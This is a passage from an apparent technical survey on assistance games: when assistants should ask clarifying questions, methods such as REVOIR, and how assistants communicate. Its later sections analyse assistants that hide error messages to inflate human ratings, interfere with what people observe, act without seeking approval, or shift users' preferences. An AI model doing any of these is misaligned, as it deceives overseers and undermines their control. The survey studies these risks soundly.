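Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is two bits for four equally likely possibilities and one bit for two.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a train to London. They may be travelling for work or pleasure, and may want a morning or an afternoon train, with all four combinations equally likely. Asking about either the purpose or the time would halve the uncertainty, from two bits to one. If the purpose doesn't affect which ticket the person needs, asking about it leaves the chance of booking the right train at 50%, so the question has no value. Asking about the time raises that chance to 100%. If booking the right train gives a reward of 1, the value of asking about the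 time is 0.5.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant assigns to the true intent. This rewards the assistant for knowing what the person wants, whether or not it can use that knowledge.

Which details matter depends on the purpose of the task. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more valuable.

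### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible intents. The right action gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and asking a question that reveals the intent reduces the reward by 0.1. If the action can't be corrected afterwards, the expected reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for acting on the more likely intent, so the assistant should ask.

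Now suppose that a wrong action does no harm and that the person can correct it, which reduces the payoff by 0.2. Acting first is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92, which is better than asking. A correction reduces the payoff by twice as much as a question does, but the person has to make one only 40% of the time.

| Situation | Ask first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| The action is final | 0.90 | 0.60 |
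| The person can correct a harmless mistake | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| A mistake also does damage worth 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mistakes are harmless, but the person notices only half of them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Mistakes are harmless, but there are ten equally likely intents | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If the AI's best guess is right with probability p, a question takes c units of effort and a correction takes k, acting first is better than asking when (1 − p)k is less than c. This holds only if mistakes are harmless, the person notices them, and one correction is enough to reveal the intent. Small departures from these conditions can reverse the choice, as the table shows.

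### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates these quantities with language models. When it answers questions, it follows these steps at each turn.

1. A model reads the conversation and proposes five possible intents in ordinary language. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid using the probabilities that a model assigns to the text itself because typos and length can distort them.
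2. The model drafts an answer based on the weighted intents. It then estimates how well the draft would serve a person with each intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the immediate reward for acting.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each one it imagines a reply from a person with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. After subtracting the cost of the question and the reply, REVOIR keeps the question with the highest average.
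4. If the person can correct the assistant, the model also imagines how a person with each intent would correct the draft, and scores the second attempt.

Let R be the immediate reward for acting and wₙ the weight of intent n. If R′ₙ is the reward for the second attempt and Cₙ the cost of the correction, REVOIR estimates the value of acting as

V_act ≈ R + (1 − w_max) · Σₙ wₙ (R′ₙ − Cₙ),

where w_max is the largest weight. In the example with two intents, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, as before. If the action is final, only R remains. REVOIR asks its best question if that has a higher value than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

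The factor 1 − w_max represents the chance that the person will need to correct the answer, but it doesn't depend on the answer's content. An answer that covers every likely intent should rarely need correcting, yet the formula still adds the expected benefit of a correction. REVOIR may therefore overestimate the value of acting in such cases.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions that includes the one about who played Santa. A language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct answer for the simulated user's true intent.

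They compared REVOIR with several other methods. A model using *ReAct* alternates between reasoning and acting, and decides for itself whether to ask. The *entropy threshold* method keeps asking until its belief is concentrated enough. A variant of REVOIR maximises information gain minus costs, instead of task reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In REVOIR and its variant, the assistant had 100 free words per message and the user had 50.

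| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |

The scores have a narrow range. Even a model that had seen the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored just 0.619. On this small model, REVOIR's main advantage was needing fewer exchanges. ReAct scored slightly higher but asked about twice as many questions when the answer was final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each question and compared the best version of each method. When the answer was final, REVOIR did better once the penalty exceeded 0.008 points per question.

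REVOIR was also the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct it. Its average fell from 1.94 questions to 1.00, and users made an average of 1.25 corrections, while the other interactive methods asked more questions. With larger word budgets, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections also fell.

REVOIR's advantage in accuracy was clearer on larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than every version of ReAct. When answers were final, the information-gain and threshold methods scored close to REVOIR, but on GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as it did.

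More reasoning did not make models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

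With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly than with any of the interactive methods, apparently because its long replies covered several interpretations, as with the Santa question. The scoring did not penalise length, so the test cannot show whether users would rather read a long answer or reply to a short question.

### Results in a simulated home

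ADAPT, the second test, is the simulated home in which users have unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. An assistant's score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups. An assistant that always asked satisfied about as many preferences but asked 11 times as many questions. All of these assistants used Llama-3.1-70B.

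REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask along the way. But the fine-tuned model had not learned that asking questions carries a penalty. REVOIR's penalty was only 0.0005 per question, so the main reason it asked so few must have been that it determined further answers would not improve its plan.

### Looking one step ahead

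Both REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues value a question as if the assistant will act straight after the answer. This can make an assistant act too early. Suppose there are four equally likely intents, each with its own action that gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. A safe compromise gives 0.6 whatever the intent. One yes-or-no question leaves two intents, so the best specific action then gives 0.5 on average, and the assistant would still choose the compromise. An assistant that looks only one step ahead therefore assigns no value to the first question and never asks it. But two questions would identify the intent and, if each reduces the reward by 0.1, leave a reward of 0.8.

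The second limitation is that REVOIR has not been tested with real users. Nine people read conversations from the question-answering test and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. However, they agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections, so real users might make fewer corrections. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic score matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases.

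Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a simulated user who brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still outperformed the other methods, even though its internal model of the user did not account for such replies.

### Teaching a model to ask

REVOIR runs many simulations before each decision, whereas training a model to ask good questions does that work in advance. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger treated a single clarifying question as part of an assistance game in *Assistance with large language models* (2022). They collected 1,771 short dialogues in which a helper clarified a vague question, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the helper. With a copy of GPT-3 playing the user, the share of answers to vague questions that exactly matched a correct one rose from 14% to 16.1%.

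In work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model failed to ask for clarification on 44.6% of vague questions. Training it on equal numbers of clear and vague questions reduced this to 7.1%, but the model then asked for clarification on 12.2% of the clear questions and gave fewer correct answers overall. How often it asked depended on the mixture of training examples, because the training did not measure the value of an answer.

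*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions that make a good response more likely. The model questioned a second model, which played a person with a hidden profile. A third model, which could see the profile, wrote an ideal response to the person's request. For each request, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal response most probable. They then fine-tuned the questioner on these conversations. After two rounds, its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

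Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on questions became worse at giving answers, so they also trained it on its own responses. They set the length of each training conversation at random, up to three turns, so the model learned what to ask but not when to stop asking.

#### Questions with a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the cost of asking into both the prompt and the reward. Their assistant can answer directly, list answers for several interpretations, or ask one question first. Its reward is

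accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer),

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. Asking pays if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Listing answers pays if the gain is more than β for each extra word.

In training, two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, played the user and the assistant under different penalties. Berant and colleagues averaged the reward for each sequence of moves over all the interpretations of a question, and trained on examples of the best sequence. They did this because rewarding the most successful conversations would have taught the assistant to copy lucky guesses.

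The table shows how often assistants asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, as the stated cost rose.

| Assistant | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, as it should, so later models may respond better, but it listed several answers so often that its reward was low. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in its training. On questions about financial documents, it asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous ones and 21% of the clear ones. Its accuracy on the ambiguous ones was 65.7, compared with 55.3 before training.

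#### Rewarding information gain

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent that handled simulated retail and airline requests. The small model's reward for a question was how much the answer raised the log probability it assigned to the user's true goal. It earned zero for staying silent. The simulated user had to withhold details unless asked about them specifically, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking vague questions.

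Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. When a larger untrained model asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so small differences there are weak evidence.

Information gain is a more reasonable substitute for value in this setting because it concerns the goal of the task rather than everything about the user. But it does not measure whether the agent can use the answer. One of the agents completed only 18% of tasks even with the user's full instructions from the start. It completed 15.4% with vague instructions and 17.8% with the trained questioner, so missing information did not cause most of its failures.

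The experiments also showed that asking questions can lower the success rate. As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success increased at first, then levelled off or declined. They attribute this to irrelevant exchanges that distracted the agent. When they instead rewarded questions that a language model judged well written, the first agent's success rate fell to 13.2%, below the rate without questions.

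#### A limited number of turns

M R and colleagues trained an image assistant on requests with known gaps, and it helped people match reference pictures with fewer questions. To make these requests, they took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

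With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistants could not ask questions, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The reward did not penalize questions, and training fixed the number of questions in advance unless the simulated user lost patience. As with STaR-GATE, the assistant therefore had little chance to learn when to stop. When it could choose when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. Training with impatient simulated users did not help, even when the test users were also impatient.

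In the study with people, participants chose when to stop. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the original, but the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Each round with the trained assistant took less time (440 seconds instead of 534) but involved more words in total (267 instead of 195). The number of questions is therefore only a rough measure of the effort an assistant requires.

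### Early answers that stay in the conversation

Acting first works well only if the assistant can recover from a wrong guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that language models often could not. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

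The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution too soon, and then rely on that solution after the user had added new information. The test did not penalise early attempts, because a conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was correct and otherwise continued until the user had nothing left to reveal. The models still did worse, which suggests that their early mistakes had a lasting effect. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the others. Repeating all the user's previous messages at each turn recovered only part of the loss.

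Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look up documents.

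To test whether the models' own replies lowered their scores, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply changed to "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Because each conversation had about six replies to replace, some of the improvements may be due to chance, but the results suggest that a few replies cause much of the drop in performance.

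An assistant deciding whether to act first should include this damage in the loss from a wrong guess. In the example with two intents, acting first was worth 0.92 and asking was worth 0.90. If a wrong first attempt reduced the value of the second by more than 0.05, asking would be better.

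## What the assistant says back

In most of the games so far, only the human has had information to share. But an assistant usually knows things that the person doesn't, such as which flights are available or whether its own code ran properly. What it says about these things changes what the person believes and decides, and sometimes what they want.

### When each side knows something the other needs

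Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, study tasks in which neither side can find the best decision alone. Telling each other everything would take too long, so each has to work out what the other needs to know. As in the conversational assistance game, the shared reward is the value of the outcome minus the effort that the messages take. Lin and colleagues built three tasks of this kind:

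- In *Assignment*, two players match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each player sees about 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer suits a paper. The scores are on a different scale for each player, so they can say that one reviewer is much better than another but cannot usefully exchange numbers.
- In *Planning*, the assistant has a database of places in a city and proposes three to visit. The user has ten preferences and a budget, and sees how well each proposal scores.
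- In *Mediation*, the assistant finds flights for two users who cannot talk to each other. They want cheap flights that arrive at about the same time and don't clash with important meetings. The assistant sees the flights and work calendars, but not the personal calendars or how much each meeting matters.

Pairs of people held 409 dialogues, which took a median of just over eight minutes. They earned about 90% of the maximum reward in Assignment and Planning and close to 100% in Mediation. Lin and colleagues then had 13 people hold 77 dialogues with a version of GPT-3 as the assistant. These pairs scored lower on average, even though their dialogues tended to be longer. The assistant asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?", invented flights, and sometimes agreed to one plan and then proposed another.

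Poor conversation was only part of GPT-3's problem. Even when the researchers gave it an entire human dialogue and asked only for the final proposal, it did much worse than people in Planning and Assignment. It had the information but could not work out the best option, which ordinary optimisation software could have done for it.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and later studies use other tasks, so they don't show how much of this gap remains. They do suggest that dialogue remained difficult for some newer models. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), small open models mostly scored much lower on reasoning tasks inside a dialogue than on the same tasks alone. Mistral Small 24B, for example, scored 0.88 on one task alone and 0.30 on it inside a dialogue. *DialToM* (2026) tested whether models could forecast where a dialogue would go, which an assistant must do to choose messages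 by their effects. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, and GPT-5 only 15% to 17%, though both scored above 93% on questions about the dialogue up to that point.

### Messages and the right to decide

An assistant with its own information has to decide how much to leave to the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this choice with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to let it act. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

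In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. In one example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained works with 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

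| Person's system | Payoff from running old-style code | Payoff from running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person cannot tell which code it has, so they do best to approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-style code immediately and waits only when the code is new-style. The person still approves only on version 2.0. An assistant with exactly the person's interests therefore runs the code without asking them half the time.

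The assistant could fix this by saying "old" or "new". The person would then approve only the code that suits their system, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can report everything it has observed. They also prove that adding possible messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the players can ignore them.

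However, a channel that is too small to carry everything can make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel. In Garber and colleagues' example, the human sees one of four equally likely signals, B1 to B4, and the assistant sees A1 or A2 with probability p each, or A3 with probability 1 − 2p. Each cell in the table is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the assistant's signal, so the average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

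| Human's signal | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant has only one possible message, it can't convey anything to the human. Its best policy is then to defer every time. The human approves only on B4, so the average is 30/4, or 7.5. If the assistant acted alone on A3, the average would drop to 29/4, or 7.25.

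With two messages, the assistant can tell the human whether it has seen A1 or A2, and it acts alone when it sees A3. The human can then approve the two cells worth 5 as well. The average rises to 39/4, or 9.75, but the assistant now defers with probability 2p, which can be arbitrarily small. With three messages, it can report every signal and always defer, for an average of 41/4.

The published numbers don't quite prove the point. With two messages, the assistant can also earn 39/4 while always deferring, if it uses one message for A1 and the other for both A2 and A3. Changing the 1 in the table to 1.5 breaks the tie, because acting alone on A3 then gives 39.5/4, while always deferring still gives 39/4. With one message, always deferring remains the best policy, so the conclusion holds for the corrected example.

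Natural language can express far more than three messages, but an assistant can still convey little to a person who reads only a short summary of its work. If the human can tell the assistant everything they have observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never asks for approval. More limited communication from the human can instead make the assistant wait for approval more often. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, letting the human send one bit raised the best average payoff from 1 to 1.3 and increased how often the assistant waited from one time in five to two in five.

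Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry about an assistant that defers less when the payoff goes up, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about. In that case, human approval has a value that the calculation misses. Their game lasts one round and has a rational human whose approval takes no effort, so we can learn little from it about how often real assistants would face this choice.

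### When a helpful assistant hides things

An assistant can also steer a decision by controlling what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant *interferes* with observations when its action gives the human less information than another action that would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. Some versions won't work with the other software on the machine. The assistant has this information but can't tell the person, because it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is therefore to remove the incompatible versions and let the person choose from the rest.

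Each removal hides a fact, but a human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which ones work. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, although they may be less certain than they could have been. If the human doesn't know the policy, their beliefs may be poorly calibrated.

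The assistant has no need to interfere in this way if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can freely tell the human what it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the assistant can always communicate this freely in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere with what someone sees to find out what they want. In Emmons and colleagues' example of the two computers, the assistant could make one look like a machine built around graphics processors and watch which one the person picks. This works if the person simply chooses what they prefer, but it shows them something false. The incentive to do this disappears if both sides can send messages freely, but not if only the assistant can, because the missing information is the human's.

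Human error can give the assistant an incentive to provide less detail, and this incentive doesn't depend on private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With their rationality parameter β at 1, this person earns an average of about 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. The summary helps because the person always expects the better setting to be worth 4, whereas a person who reads the manual sometimes learns that it is worth only 1 and then chooses less carefully. The model leaves out the effort of reading a long document, which is the more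 obvious reason to prefer a summary.

Hiding information also keeps the human from contributing all they could. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose one of five products, each with one attribute that only the person could see and another that the assistant might see. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the products, which amounted to choosing for them. When the person was more rational, the assistant did better by hiding fewer. If the assistant could see none of the products' attributes, hiding products only lowered the reward.

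### Why a shared reward should favour honesty

The usual argument for expecting honesty in an assistance game starts from the fact that the assistant gains nothing merely from the human believing something false. Suppose a lie would lead the human to the best action. If the assistant knows which action is best, it can truthfully recommend it, and a human who trusts the assistant will take it, so the lie has no advantage over the truth.

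Emmons and colleagues prove, in their theorem about free messages, that if the assistant can send the human everything it knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the human takes observations at face value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar result about the human's honesty in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their version of the game, the human has no incentive to lie to a robot that serves the human's preferences.

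The assistant may even have reason to reveal its own failures. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should not run it, and the pair earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on before installing, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average.

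These results show that honesty is among the best policies, but other policies may do equally well. They assume that the human responds sensibly to the truth, that the reward depends on what really happened, and that the human's preferences stay the same whatever the assistant says.

### A wrong model of the listener

An assistant chooses its words by predicting how the human will react, so a wrong prediction can lead it to mislead the human even when their goals don't conflict. Suppose a person should cancel a trip if the risk of a storm is above 30%, and the real risk is 20%. The assistant predicts that this person will halve any risk it reports, so it says 40% to lead them to the correct figure. If the person takes the 40% at face value instead, they cancel a trip they should have taken.

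The human can also misread the assistant. In the file-deletion game, the human can infer from a request for approval that the code is new-style, but only by thinking about why the assistant is asking. Garber and colleagues show that when people ignore such clues, giving them more information can lower the joint payoff, so an assistant could do better by telling them less.

### A reward based on what the human sees

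The argument for honesty also fails if training rewards the assistant for how its work looks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people who compare the results see only part of what happened. The evaluator sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the true course of events s, and rates the result by its expected value under that belief:

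G_obs = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s),

where G is the true value. Training then favours whatever raises G_obs, even if G stays the same or falls.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, that half of all attempts work, and that an evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance of success. An assistant that leaves errors visible is rated 0.8 for each success and 0 for each failure, or 0.4 on average. One that hides errors is rated 0.8 every time, which is twice as high, although the true average value is 0.5 in both cases. They call this *deceptive inflation*.

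Lang and colleagues also describe *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. Suppose it cannot hide errors but can prove each success with a long log, and the effort of reading each log reduces the value to the user by 0.05. Providing the logs raises the assistant's average rating from 0.4 to 0.475 but lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0.475. They prove that when what happened fully determines the observations, a policy that is optimal for the ratings but not for the true reward must have at least one of these two faults.

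The gap would close if evaluators knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. In the example, they would know that a clean record from an assistant that hides errors means only a 50% chance of success, and would rate it 0.5. An assistant that showed its errors would get 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, which also averages 0.5, so hiding errors would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues consider this much knowledge unrealistic.

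Training in an assistance game has the same problem if the reward comes from a language-model judge that sees only the conversation, because an assistant can fool such a judge just as it can fool a person. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) proposes adding a monitor that examines the agent's full record. For each criticism that a verifier can confirm from the record, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

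### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant can influence people without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting θ change during the game, with probabilities that depend on the assistant's actions. A shared reward then no longer determines what the assistant should do, because the assistant's actions affect what that reward will be.

In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him at the time, and each later one is worth 100. A system that adds up these momentary rewards gains from changing his preferences if it will interact with him for more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can have either of two sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's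 long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

Shortening the system's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy. A system that optimizes only for the next click may choose clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then makes them lose trust in its recommendations. A system that plans further ahead would predict that loss of trust.

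Sticking to the person's original preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him, even though each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

The table summarises the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared.

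| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
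| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Limits the system and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

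Several of these objectives compare the assistant's behaviour with doing nothing. That baseline is hard to define in a conversation, where silence or a refusal can also change someone's mind. Forbidding all influence would not make sense either, since people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that a game with the same rewards and probabilities as Bob's can describe influence that most people would welcome. A designer therefore cannot use the mathematics alone to decide which kind of influence to allow.

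## Mistaken messages and mistaken models of the speaker

In the hotel example, an assistant that assumes a very careful speaker (α = 4) hears "hotel" and puts the probability of "no parking wanted" at 0.94, because it expects only one in 17 guests who want parking to leave it out. The true share could be much higher, for four different reasons:

- The guest said "hotel with parking", but the microphone cut off the last two words.
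- The guest wants parking but believes that every hotel in town has it.
- The guest knows the facts and leaves parking out to save £10 a night, although parking on the street will cost them £30.
- The guest often leaves out details that matter, and the assistant expected more careful wording.

The assistant makes the same mistake when it applies Bayes' rule in all four cases, because it receives the same word. Each case needs a different change to the assistant's model of the human.

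### Words that arrive wrong or carry no information

Let u be the words a person meant to say and v the words that reach the assistant. The standard update treats v as if it were u. An assistant that allows for slips and mishearing instead uses

P(v | θ) = Σ_u P(v | u) · πᴴ(u | θ),

where P(v | u) is the chance that u arrives as v. If the microphone cuts off "with parking" one time in ten, the assistant will hear "hotel" from about 15% of guests who want parking, rather than 6%. Its belief that the guest doesn't want parking should then be 0.87 instead of 0.94. For an assistant that asks a question whenever its belief is below 0.9, this much noise is enough to make it ask.

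Context can help a robot recover misheard words. In a demonstration from *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a person put a bowl and some milk on the table and asked for the cereal, but the speech recogniser produced "Can you pass the CD box?" The robot saw no CD, and it inferred from the bowl and milk that the person was probably making cereal, or possibly coffee. "Cereal box" also sounds more like "CD box" than "coffee" does, so the robot fetched the cereal.

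The robot first uses a language model to turn the transcript into a command, and accepts the command if it is valid and probable enough. Otherwise, it infers the person's likely goals from their actions, much as CLIPS does, and works out what help the person would need for each goal. It then multiplies the probability of each possible request by how well the request fits the transcript.

To test this, the researchers recorded 280 spoken instructions for tasks in a simulated home. They made further versions with background noise, one of four accents, or a word replaced by a similar-sounding one, for a total of 3,080 recordings. They also filmed 36 scenes in which a person making breakfast asked a real robot for help. The table shows how often each method identified the right task.

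| Method | Simulated home | Filmed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only (Whisper) | 64% | 50% |
| Actions only | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini Pro, speech and actions | 70% | 64% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 100% |

Given only the speech, Gemini made fewer transcription errors than Whisper (27% of words compared with 39%) but identified the right task equally often. In the simulated home, about 70% of SIFToM's wrong guesses were still useful to the person, versus less than 40% for the other models.

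Speech recognition has improved since 2024, so a current system would probably need this kind of correction less often. SIFToM uses the context only when the transcript looks doubtful. If noise turns "tomato" into a clear "potato", and there are potatoes in the kitchen, the robot may fetch a potato without considering what the person is cooking. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals in advance.

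Some replies arrive intact but contain no information about the user's intent. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests of REVOIR, for example, the simulated user brushed off one in five questions. A good human model would treat such a reply as equally likely under every intent, so the assistant's belief would not change. REVOIR's human model did not include these replies, but REVOIR still scored highest on both Llama models tested when the user could not correct its answer. When the user could correct it, REVOIR scored highest on the larger model. On the smaller one, it came within 0.004 of the variant that maximises information gain, while asking about half as many questions. REVOIR and that variant remained accurate even when up to 90% of replies were empty, while the ReAct assistants became less accurate.

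This robustness is not very surprising, because ignoring a moderate amount of inattention changes the decision only for borderline questions. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1 and one in five questions gets no useful answer, the assistant should ask only when a real answer would add at least 0.125 to the reward, instead of 0.1. If 90% of questions got no useful answer, the threshold would be 1 and nearly every question would waste the user's time, but the accuracy score did not include wasted time. The simulated user also never gave a wrong answer, which would have moved the assistant's belief in the wrong direction. Real users give both unhelpful and wrong answers, and simulated users are unrealistic in other ways too.

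### False beliefs about the world

A person can say exactly what they mean and still mislead the assistant if they are wrong about the facts. Suppose one in five of the guests who want parking believe that every hotel in town has it. Those guests will say only "hotel", however carefully they speak. An assistant that hears "hotel" should then assign a probability of 0.80 to "no parking wanted", even if everyone else speaks with α = 4.

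The standard update assumes that the person knows what the assistant knows, so it interprets a mistake as a preference. To avoid this, the assistant has to treat the person's beliefs, m, as a second hidden quantity:

b′(θ, m) ∝ b(θ, m) · πᴴ(u | θ, m).

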